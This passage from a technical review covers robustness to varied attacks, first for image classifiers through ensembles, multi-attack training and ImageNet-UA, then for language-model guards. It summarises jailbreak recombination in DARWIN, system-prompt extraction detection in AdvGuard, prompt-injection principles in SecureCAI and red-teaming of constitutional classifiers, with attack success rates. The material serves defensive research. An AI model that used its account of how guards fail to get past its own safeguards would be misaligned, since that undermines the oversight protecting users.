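| The adversarially trained network | 45% | 87% |
| BaRT | 84.5% | 17% |
| Both at once | 55.5% | 36.5% |

If the attacker could target only one defence at a time, the defender would do best to use the trained network 64% of the time, which would guarantee 60% accuracy. But the attack on both defences at once would cut that mix's accuracy to 49%. When the attacker can also use this joint attack, the defender does best to use the trained network 83% of the time, which guarantees 52%. Mixing the two defences therefore raises guaranteed accuracy by about seven points over the trained network alone, compared with 15 points if the attacker could target only one defence at a time.

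The full game had seven defences, and the guaranteed accuracy was 56% when the system used one defence at a time. The best mix used one network 27% of the time, even though an attack aimed at that network cut its accuracy to 0%, because it kept at least 55% accuracy against attacks aimed at the others. The attacker's best response used only attacks aimed at two defences at once, most often the two adversarially trained networks.

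Accuracy on attacked pictures rose to 63% when the system could average the answers of up to four defences, compared with 45% for the best single defence. Choosing among the same groups with equal probability gave 54%. The system that reached 63% classified 93.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. When the system could also reject a picture if no label had the most votes, it stopped 82% of attacks, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to about 83%.

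These gains depend on the list of attacks. The tests used new pictures but the same attacks that had determined the mix, so they don't measure protection against new attacks. The list also had no attack on three or more defences at once, and the paper says its method doesn't scale well beyond two. In a trial on three undefended networks, the joint attack left each with 32% to 63% accuracy, although ordinary attacks can bring such networks close to zero. A better joint attack would probably lower the 63% figure.

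### Layers around language models

Developers often surround a language model with several safeguards, such as a filter on requests and another on responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the failures of seven safeguards overlapped, so there is little reason to assume that such layers fail independently. The overlap may occur because some harmful requests are more likely to get past any safeguard.

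Filters may also make the same mistakes if they are copies of one language model with different instructions. Results in *AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check of this on ordinary exam questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 76.5% of 153 multiple-choice questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Combining six such answers to each question raised this to 79.7%. A majority vote of six would have reached about 91% if the errors had been independent, so the model mostly got the same questions wrong each time.

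Larger groups can even be more vulnerable to attack. Yue and colleagues tested several systems in which language-model agents pass messages to each other and sometimes use tools. Under attack, a single model lost 7.6 points of accuracy on average, while three of the group designs, including one with a dedicated safeguard, lost 17 to 18. The attacks affected half the agents in each group, and bad information could then spread to the rest.

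AutoRAS, the system that Yue and colleagues propose, learns where to put safety components within a group of agents. It has five of them:

- A filter that removes hostile instructions from the input.
- A check that forms its own judgement of the question.
- A guard that reviews planned uses of tools.
- An audit of the steps that led to an answer.
- A procedure for settling disagreements between agents.

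AutoRAS writes each design as a sequence of up to 16 symbols, which stand for these components, ordinary tasks such as writing code, and ways of connecting agents. A small network picks the symbols one at a time, and a compiler turns the sequence into a working group. After each run, a language model looks for failures. The design then receives a reward

R = αu + ρr_ext + ηr_int − βc

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_ext and r_int fall with each external or internal failure, c is the cost, and the Greek letters are fixed weights. Training makes the network produce designs in proportion to their rewards, so it keeps several good arrangements instead of settling on one.

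Across four sets of tasks, AutoRAS's average accuracy fell by 2.1 points under attack, from 74.3% to 72.1%. The best of the other systems reached 62.0% under attack. The feedback on failures mattered most. Without it, accuracy under attack on the exam questions fell from 82.4% to 71.9%, even though all five safety components were still available. The placement of the components therefore mattered as well as the choice of components.

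Yue and colleagues also tested the trained system on stronger attack variants from two other collections, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, which they had not used in training. Accuracy on the exam questions was 81.2% and 81.7%, compared with 82.4% under the original attacks. On MSMARCO, a set of search questions, it was 86.3% and 85.0%, compared with 88.8%. These drops are small, but so were the tests. MSMARCO had only 80 test questions, so the fall from 88.8% to 85.0% is a difference of three answers.

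The new variants were also stronger versions of two types of attack already covered by the original tests: attacks on an agent's instructions and attacks that spread between agents. Nobody designed them specifically against AutoRAS. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the kinds of attack they evaluated. The tests measured whether the agents still answered questions correctly, not whether they would refuse a harmful request.

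The same designs worked on three other language models, and the average loss under attack across all four was 1.3 points. Each run used a single model throughout, so these tests don't show whether a group of different models would share fewer mistakes.

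## Does training image classifiers on a few attacks protect them against others?

Designers can also recombine attacks before deployment by training one classifier on several kinds of altered picture, hoping it will resist other kinds too. This gives partial protection, mostly against changes that resemble the training attacks. In a test of 16 classifiers built to be robust, every classifier did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

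### Three ways to mix attacks

Adversarial training is a minimax problem, because the designer minimises a loss that the attacker maximises. Suppose there are k threat models, and let Lᵢ(x) be the highest loss that an attacker can cause on picture x within threat model i. The designer can then train in three ways:

- Take the worst. The loss for each picture is the largest of L₁(x), …, Lₖ(x), which amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the union of all k threat models.
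- Take the average. The loss is (L₁(x) + … + Lₖ(x)) / k.
- Sample one. Each training step picks one attack at random and uses its loss alone.

Taking the worst or the average loss requires running all k attacks on every picture, so computation grows in proportion to k. Sampling takes about as much computation as training on a single attack. Its expected gradient equals that of the average loss, but any one step may make the model more robust to one attack and less robust to the others.

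Scoring involves a similar choice between averaging accuracy across attacks and letting the attacker choose the better attack for each picture. If each of two attacks fools a model on 40% of pictures, the average accuracy is 60%. If the attacker can choose, accuracy stays at 60% when both attacks fool the same pictures but falls to 20% when they fool different ones. Overlapping failures help the defender here because the attacker needs only one attack that works, whereas they hurt a group of filters because an attack has to beat every filter.

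### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, in one simple task, no model can do well against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each feature of the input, while an ℓ1 attack limits the total size of the changes.

In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, and d weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the sign of the sum of all d equals y with probability Φ(α).

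Suppose that d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 95%, so η = 0.02. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. A classifier can rely on either kind of feature:

| The classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong feature, but a change of 2 hardly affects a sum that is typically about 200. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 10,000 weak features but cannot reverse the strong one.

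Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak feature of inputs labelled +1 by 0.04. These inputs then have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce exactly the same mixture by reversing the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. No classifier can distinguish the two groups, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. A similar conflict arises between ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts, which can hide a strong feature among the weak ones.

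Real pictures are much more complicated than this, and the trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh measured on CIFAR-10 was milder. They allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, ℓ1 changes of up to 2,000/255 in total, and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. In each test, the attacker could choose the better of two attacks for every picture:

| Training | Accuracy against ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | Accuracy against ℓ∞ or rotation |
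|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, taking the average | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, taking the worst | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks was clearly better than training on one. A single model that matched the specialist on each attack could have reached 66.2% in the first test, so the trade-off lowered the score by about five points. The best model's averages also imply that only about 6% of pictures withstood one of these attacks but not the other. The rest withstood both or neither, probably because some pictures are easier to classify under any small change.

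How well protection transferred depended on which attack a model trained on and which it was tested against. The model trained only on ℓ1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes, compared with 71.0% for the model trained only on ℓ∞ changes. The model trained only on rotations had no protection against ℓ∞ changes.

Training on several attacks can also leave weaknesses that standard tests miss. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a model trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes reached only about 50% accuracy under attack, although separate models, each trained on one kind, resisted that kind well. (An ℓ2 attack is limited by the length of the whole change, the measure used for randomised smoothing.) The model had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these pictures are black, and an ℓ∞ attack cannot raise them past the threshold. The other attacks can, by concentrating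 on a few pixels. But the gradient below the threshold is zero, so the gradient-based attacks used in training missed these changes, which gradient-free attacks found easily.

### Attackers can combine changes too

Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who divided their budget between two kinds of change, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. Against the best CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ pixel changes and rotations, this lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

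Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes helped the attacker much less, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. If a model is roughly linear near each picture, the effects of two pixel changes add up. Suppose one change would do damage D₁ with the whole budget and another would do D₂. Using a share β of the budget on the first and the rest on the second does damage βD₁ + (1 − β)D₂, which cannot exceed the larger of D₁ and D₂. This limit does not apply to rotations, because they move pixels instead of adding to their values.

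Composite adversarial training responds to such attackers by training on sequences of basic changes. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses changes in hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, together with ordinary ℓ∞ changes. Six changes can occur in 720 different orders. The paper also tests its ImageNet model on each change separately:

| Training | No attack | Hue | Rotation | Brightness | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) |
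|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 62.4% | 38.1% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 28.9% |
| Composite | 60.0% | 51.0% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 20.9% |

Composite training gained 13 points against changes in hue and lost eight against ℓ∞ changes, compared with training on ℓ∞ changes alone. The ordinary model did about as well as the composite-trained model on hue and much better on rotation and brightness, because its accuracy was higher to begin with. Composite training is therefore useful mainly to someone who also needs protection against pixel changes.

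The composite model's training sequences included all of these attacks, so none was new to it. The basic changes are also fairly weak. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, point out that rotating or recolouring a whole picture gives an attacker less freedom than moving or recolouring each pixel separately.

### ImageNet-UA and attacks left out of training

ImageNet-UA is a benchmark that tests image classifiers on attacks that the classifiers' designers should not have used in training. Kang and colleagues released its scoring method in August 2019. An early version used eight attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG version, artificial fog, artificial snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise.

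These attacks are hard to compare because each has its own scale of strength. A model may seem to resist warping, for example, when the test has merely used too little of it. To calibrate an attack, Kang and colleagues trained models on that same attack and recorded the best accuracy they could reach at each strength. They then chose six strengths for each attack so that these best accuracies resembled those for ℓ∞ changes. A model's score against attack A is

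100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies at those strengths)

A score of 100 therefore means that the model did as well as models that trained on the attack.

The team trained 48 models on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The overall score leaves out ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, which designers may use in training, and averages the other six attacks. Of these, ℓ1 changes are the closest relatives of the permitted training attacks. The scores of models that trained on ℓ∞ changes show how misleading the standard test can be:

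| Largest pixel change in training | Score against ℓ∞ changes | Average score on the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to 4/255, stronger training improved resistance to both ℓ∞ changes and other attacks. Beyond 8/255, the models specialised in ℓ∞ changes and resisted other attacks less well. Choosing by ℓ∞ score alone would have favoured the model trained at 16/255, although the one trained at 4/255 protected better against the other attacks.

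Training on ℓ2 changes did better, with an average score of up to 50.7 and large gains against every attack except fog. Adding ℓ∞ changes doubled the computation but raised the score only to 50.9, while specialists scored above 80 on every attack. The second attack seems to have added almost no coverage because it was so similar to the first.

Training on random combinations of harmless picture edits also helped a little. AugMix, which does this and uses no attacks, raised one network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

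### The larger benchmark

The latest version of the paper, from 2023, has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Its main score is now the average accuracy over eight of them at medium strength. These eight include overlaying wood grain or coloured polygons, lowering the resolution of parts of a picture, and shifting its colour channels in horizontal bands. Kang and colleagues also checked that people could still recognise the altered pictures. People labelled 91.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals. The figure was only 80.2% for the attack that shifts colour channels, so some of the models' errors on that attack may be reasonable.

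These are some of the results on the full ImageNet:

| Model | No attack | ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 | Average over eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 changes | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
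| Vision transformer, trained on ℓ∞ changes | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to ℓ∞ changes, but it did almost twice as well on the other attacks as the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ changes. The two networks differ greatly in size and age, so this comparison does not show that adversarial training is useless. Such training helped a ResNet-50 considerably, and among adversarially trained models, robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to the other attacks tended to rise together. But the ℓ∞ score is a poor guide for choosing between different kinds of model.

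DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled pictures, had the best result, 27.7%, but that figure may be too high. When Kang and colleagues used AutoAttack's stronger methods, DINOv2's accuracy against ℓ∞ changes fell from 15.3% to zero. The eight other attacks search for alterations in the same way as the weaker ℓ∞ test, so they may also have missed some that would fool the model.

The benchmark also tests multi-attack training on CIFAR-10. A method that trains on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, using noise from a learned generator, averaged 51.1% on the new attacks, compared with 39.8% for training on ℓ∞ changes alone. The variety of attacks probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the model may also have used extra training data. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures matches that of a version in MultiRobustBench that did. A model trained on ℓ∞ changes alone, with a dataset 1,000 times larger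 made by an image generator, reached 51.5%.

### One broad threat model

Instead of listing attacks, designers can try to train on every change that people would not notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated this set by comparing how two pictures affect a neural network. The perceptual distance between pictures x and x′ is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

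where φ(x) is a long list of numbers that describes the activity in the network's layers, after rescaling. In perceptual adversarial training, the attacker may use any picture whose distance from the original stays below a fixed limit. To check the measure, the team showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether they were the same. Across different attacks and strengths, the distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

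Laidlaw and colleagues compared this method with training directly on four attacks: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, small displacements of pixels, and recolouring. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker could choose the most effective of the four for each picture, the results were:

| Training | No attack | Best of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| All four, sampling one | 85.2% | 0.7% |
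| All four, taking the average | 86.8% | 14.7% |
| All four, taking the worst | 84.0% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, using the classifier's own layers | 82.4% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, using a separate network | 71.6% | 27.8% |

Models given perceptual training matched or beat models trained on the test attacks, and training them took a quarter of the time of training on the worst or the average of several attacks. When a separate network measured distance, they also lost more accuracy on ordinary pictures.

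The perceptual models had not trained on the four attacks, but their training threat model already covered much of what those attacks do. Laidlaw and colleagues describe small pixel changes and displacements as nearly contained in the perceptual set. Their perceptual attack could fool a classifier on nearly every ImageNet picture where ℓ2 changes or displacements could. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing a broad threat model than for resistance to attacks outside it. Stickers that cover part of a picture, for example, lie outside the perceptual set because people can see them.

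The protection was weak even inside the set. The strongest perceptual attack cut the best model's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset.

ImageNet-UA is a harder test, since only two of its eight main attacks, JPEG and warping, are versions of ones that Laidlaw and colleagues had used in their tests. Kang and colleagues adapted warping from the displacement attack. On the 100-class subset, perceptual training averaged 26.2%, only slightly more than the 25.0% from training on ℓ2 changes. The score rose to 29.5% with variation regularisation, a penalty from Dai and colleagues on large changes in the model's internal features.

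### Good averages and bad worst cases

MultiRobustBench tested 16 CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The nine kinds were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, recolouring, two kinds of spatial distortion, two kinds of JPEG attack and perceptual attacks. Dai and colleagues scored a model's accuracy on each attack as a percentage of the accuracy that a small network reached after training on that attack. A model's average score is the mean over all 180 attacks, and its worst-case score is the lowest of the 180.

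The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. A specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model that scored 3.30 classified at most 3.3% of pictures correctly under its worst attack, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Different models led the average and worst-case rankings. The model with the best average score was trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes with extra data, and it classified 88.9% of ordinary pictures correctly. The model with the best worst-case score combined perceptual training with variation regularisation and classified only 72.5% correctly. The model in third place for the worst case, with a score of 2.47, was not trained on attacks. Its designers instead trained it to keep its internal activity stable.

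According to the leaderboard, the two top-ranked models trained on threat models that covered only about 9% and 12% of the attacks. But many of the other attacks were closely related to the training attacks. Of the 180 attacks, 60 are ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes, so a model trained on weaker versions of them has an advantage in the average score. Spatial distortions were the hardest to resist, and no model averaged more than 38.48 against the warping attack from ImageNet-UA.

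A worst-case score can depend on a single extreme setting, although dividing by the specialist's accuracy partly corrects for this. Dai and colleagues also found that some common improvements raise only the average. In a separate experiment with perceptual training, adding a million artificial pictures raised the average but hardly changed the worst case. Training for longer raised the average but lowered the worst case, mainly because the models became worse at resisting warping.

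Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that leading CIFAR-10 models still have a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness, and ranks worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the field's most important open problem. The review also describes work from 2025 on retraining models as new attacks appear, instead of trying to cover every attack in advance.

### Training on 21 attacks

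In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on far more kinds of attack than earlier work had. They used 17 attacks from ImageNet-UA, along with a perceptual attack and ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes.

They first took a model that already resisted ℓ∞ changes, trained it further on one attack at a time, and recorded how its accuracy against each attack changed. Training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes made the model more resistant to most other attacks, but training on most other attacks made it less resistant to these three. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. This may be partly because the starting model had more resistance to pixel changes to lose.

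Wang and colleagues give an approximate condition for when such training helps. If training on one attack moves the model's parameters by a distance s, the change in average risk is at most about

−|g| s cos ψ + ½ λ s²

Here g is the gradient of the average risk, ψ is the angle between g and the gradient for the chosen attack, and λ measures the curvature of the risk. The formula guarantees an improvement only if ψ is less than 90 degrees and s is smaller than 2|g| cos ψ / λ. Training on one attack for too long can therefore undo earlier gains, even when its gradient points in a useful direction. This is a reason to switch attacks often.

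Calibrated Adversarial Sampling chooses one attack to train on at each step. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machines to play. An attack gets a higher probability if recent training on it has reduced the loss, either for that attack or for others. Attacks that the method has rarely tried also get a bonus, so that it keeps gathering information about them.

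On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy under attack was as follows. The times are averages over three datasets.

| Further training | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | – |
| One attack at random | 51.4% | 40 minutes |
| Average of all attacks | 51.5% | 13.1 hours |
| All attacks, with adjustments for conflicting gradients | 52.1% | 13.3 hours |
| Calibrated Adversarial Sampling | 51.8% | 40 minutes |

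The new method beat random sampling only slightly, by about as much as its own results varied between runs. More importantly, training on one attack per step gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all 21, in a twentieth of the time. Random sampling had failed badly in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues started from a robust model and trained it for only ten further passes through the data. They also measured average accuracy, which hides a failure against a single attack.

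All 21 attacks in this test were part of the training, so the 51.8% does not measure protection against new ones. Another experiment gives a better indication, because Wang and colleagues added the attacks to the training in groups and tracked accuracy against every group. Resistance to a group that included blur and coloured polygons rose clearly once it was added, so training on the earlier attacks had left classifiers vulnerable to much of it. The same was true of a group that included whirlpool distortions and coloured dots. Before that group was added, training on a group that included fog slightly reduced resistance to it.

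## Do language-model guards generalise from known attack strategies to new ones?

Language-model guards can stop some attack strategies that were missing from their training. In tests, the share stopped has ranged from under half to nearly all, depending largely on how much the new strategies had in common with the old ones. A guard is a classifier that reads the requests sent to a language model, the model's responses, or both, and blocks what it classes as harmful. Many guards are smaller language models that developers have trained further for this job. The attacks on guarded models are mostly jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer that the protected model would normally refuse to give.

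### Attacks with no measure of distance

Designers of image classifiers can limit an attack by how much it changes the pixels, because a small enough change doesn't affect the true label. Text has no equivalent limit, because changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, and a dangerous request can be completely rewritten and still be just as dangerous.

Qi and colleagues, who developed DARWIN, limit attacks by intent instead. Let x be a harmful request and π a sequence of strategies that disguises it. C(x, π(x)) is 1 if the disguised version still asks for the same thing and 0 if it does not. The risk for a guard G is then

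Risk(G) = average over x of [ maximum over π of C(x, π(x)) × miss(G, π(x)) ]

where the miss is 1 if the guard lets the prompt through. This has the same form as the adversarial risk for images, but a pool of strategies replaces the ball of pixel changes. Nobody can calculate C exactly, so Qi and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the intent had survived. Using a different judge changed DARWIN's measured attack success by at most one percentage point.

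Training a guard on a pool of strategies makes sense if most new attacks reuse known strategies, singly or in mixtures. Suppose that a share s of new attacks do so, and that the guard misses a share a of these and a larger share b of the rest. Overall, it misses

s × a + (1 − s) × b

If the guard misses 5% of attacks that use known strategies and 26% of those that use unfamiliar ones, it would miss about 7% of new attacks when nine in ten reuse known strategies, and 15.5% when half do. Tests on families of attack excluded from training estimate the miss rate for unfamiliar strategies. The share of new attacks that reuse known strategies is unknown, and it can change, because attackers have a reason to move towards whatever the guard misses.

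DARWIN gives some indirect evidence about how well attackers can do by reusing known strategies. Its attacking half normally collects strategies from public sources and recombines those it already has. When Qi and colleagues cut off the public sources, its success rate fell from 99.7% to 87.5% against Qwen3Guard, an openly available guard, and from 78.2% to 52.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. Reworking 50 starting strategies was therefore enough to produce many effective attacks, but strategies from public sources helped a lot against Claude, the harder target.

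### What explains DARWIN's gain?

DARWIN's pool starts with 50 strategies and grows to 200. The system discards any candidate that closely resembles a strategy in the pool and tries the others on a small language model. It keeps those that succeed at least 80% of the time.

The guard starts as the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and goes through 20 rounds of training. In each round, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests, trying up to 20 times per request to make the current guard misclassify it. The guard then trains on the disguised requests and the originals, with their correct labels.

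The 20 rounds use 10,000 examples in total, of which 500 are disguised harmful requests. The guard therefore trains on at most 500 of the eight million possible sequences, or one in 16,000. If it stops the others, it must have learned something more general than a list of sequences.

To test this, Qi and colleagues set aside whole families of attack, which they separated by how the attacks work and not by their wording. They combined 30 strategies from these families with 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guard, and removed near-duplicates by computer and by hand. The results were:

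| Training | Excluded attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| DARWIN at the 50-strategy stage | 54% |
| Further training with the pool fixed at 50 | 49% |
| Pool grown to 200, without feedback from the current guard | 38% |
| DARWIN at the 200-strategy stage | 26% |

Adding strategies to the pool accounts for about 11 points of the gain, and using the current guard's mistakes to guide those additions accounts for another 12. Training longer on the same strategies contributes little.

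This experiment cannot separate the effect of having more strategies from the effect of having more varied ones, because DARWIN admits only strategies that differ from those it already has, and nobody tested adding 150 near-copies instead. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained guards for Anthropic's models, keeping the amount of training data fixed while increasing the number of ways they transformed it. Detection generally improved, so variety seems to help even without more examples.

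Continued interaction also helped on nine public benchmarks of harmful prompts. These benchmarks include many undisguised requests, so they test generalisation less directly:

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before further training | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks, made with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
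| Growing pool, without feedback from the current guard | 91.7% |
| DARWIN | 95.0% |

With 200 strategies, a guard trained on new attacks made against its current version caught 2.9 percentage points more attacks than one trained on a fixed set. Doubling the fixed pool from 100 to 200 strategies raised the share caught by 2.2 points. Without feedback, training on a growing pool did slightly worse than training on all 200 strategies from the start. Qi and colleagues list only one random seed, so differences this small may partly reflect chance.

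A guard can also catch more new attacks simply by flagging any unusual wording. DARWIN's guard let through nearly all ordinary questions on six benchmarks, but it flagged 20% of a set of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. That share rose to 41% when Qi and colleagues left disguised harmless requests out of the training, and to 75% when they left out all harmless requests. Both of the guards trained this way caught more harmful prompts than the full version. The test on excluded families contained only harmful requests, so it does not measure how often the guard would flag harmless ones written in the same unfamiliar styles.

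### How new were the excluded attacks?

Researchers can control which attacks they use in their own training, but not everything the underlying model was trained on earlier. Qwen3Guard had been trained on harmful prompts before DARWIN began, and public text may contain some of the excluded strategies. Qi and colleagues therefore use "unseen" to mean only that an attack was absent from their own training.

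Three other papers report tests on attacks left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* left out one family of attacks at a time when testing AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract hidden instructions. In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant for cybersecurity analysts on written principles. Sharma and colleagues also started from written rules, but used them to train separate guards called constitutional classifiers.

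| System | Attacks left out of training | Got through | Results on harmless use | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARWIN | 30 strategies from excluded families | 26% | 20% of risky-looking requests flagged | An 8-billion-parameter model reads each request |
| AdvGuard | One of four families at a time | 0.02% | No false alarms in this test, up to 3.4% in mixed traffic | 33 milliseconds per query |
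| SecureCAI | Four types, 5,000 samples each | 7.9% | 95.1% accuracy on harmless tasks | About 23% more delay |
| Constitutional classifiers | 5,681 attempts | Under 5% | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% more computation |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the attacks and the definitions of success differ. AdvGuard's near-perfect score probably comes from a pattern that all four families share. The detector links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one and looks for unusually large groups of closely related queries. A small neural network then receives the strength and arrangement of the links, but not the words. If all four families produce similar groups, leaving one out removes little information.

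Another AdvGuard experiment supports this explanation. The statistical filter that picks out large groups does not learn from examples of attacks, yet it caught at least 99.7% of attack queries in three sets of conversations. The neural network mainly reduced false alarms, which fell from 6.7% to 3.2% on the most varied set.

False alarms matter more in real use than in the test on excluded families, where half the samples were attacks. If one query in 1,000 is an attack and the detector flags 3.4% of harmless queries, it will raise about 34 false alarms for every attack it catches. AdvGuard also needs at least 30 related queries before it can start its graph analysis. Until then, it relies on a classifier that processes each query separately and that caught 69% of attacks in the conversation tests.

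### Training on written principles

Written principles describe what a model should refuse, and that description may stay the same when attackers change their strategy. SecureCAI has five principles, one of which requires the assistant to keep an analyst's instructions separate from any instructions in the material it is analysing. Ali and colleagues trained the assistant to prefer responses that follow these principles over ones that break them.

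Attacks from the six categories used in training succeeded 4.3% of the time, and attacks from the four left out succeeded 7.9% of the time. Against an assistant trained on general-purpose principles, attacks from those four categories succeeded 50.5% of the time. This would be strong evidence of generalisation if the experiment were better documented. Ali and colleagues do not name the underlying model. Their training set and main test set both contain 51,750 samples, and they do not explain how they separated the two, so the 4.3% may partly reflect memorised examples. The four left-out categories are also broad and well known. The training data included 15,670 samples from a public benchmark of attacks, and some of these may have used strategies similar to those in the left-out categories.

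Constitutional classifiers rely on a longer list of permitted and forbidden content, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. A language model writes example requests and responses for each category. The team then translates, rephrases or disguises these examples, sometimes in several ways at once. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the response as it appears and can stop it partway through. The response classifier may generalise better because an answer that helps an attacker has to contain harmful information, whichever strategy produced it.

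Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on ten questions related to chemical weapons. The 5,681 attempts in the table used techniques that were not among the transformations used in training. Some were entirely new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. With the classifiers, the model blocked over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% with its ordinary safety training alone. The true rate with classifiers may be slightly lower, because the team chose their thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in a larger dataset that included these attempts.

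There were about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. False alarms were more common on harmless chemistry questions, which matters to students and chemists even if it barely changes the average.

Sharma and colleagues tested an earlier prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on most questions in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result is weak evidence about a guard that people could use in practice. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

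### When attackers adapt

People who adapt their attacks to a particular guard usually find some that work, although stronger guards make the search much longer. The table's figures for excluded attacks don't measure this. DARWIN's excluded prompts, for example, were the same for every guard, and nobody revised them after a failure.

Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. But when DARWIN's attacker could disguise requests from the same benchmark and try up to 60 times for each, it got 99.7% of them past the guard.

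Training against one adaptive attacker does not necessarily protect against another. Qi and colleagues also used DARWIN to attack four language models that other teams had trained in similar contests between an attacker and a defender, and it succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests. A separately designed attacker might find similar weaknesses in DARWIN's own guard.

With AdvGuard in place, two attack programs that revise their queries after each reply recovered the exact hidden instructions at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. The programs could respond to AdvGuard's refusals, but nobody redesigned them to avoid the patterns it detects. The tests also covered only attacks within a single session.

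Human attackers have tested constitutional classifiers more thoroughly. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of attack that got past the first generation, and replaced its separate checks with a classifier that reads each response together with the request. To save computation, the next version used a small classifier to screen all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The final version does the initial screening with a probe of the protected model's internal activity, which takes little computation, and combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's for suspicious exchanges. These two scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which helps to explain why the combination caught more attacks.

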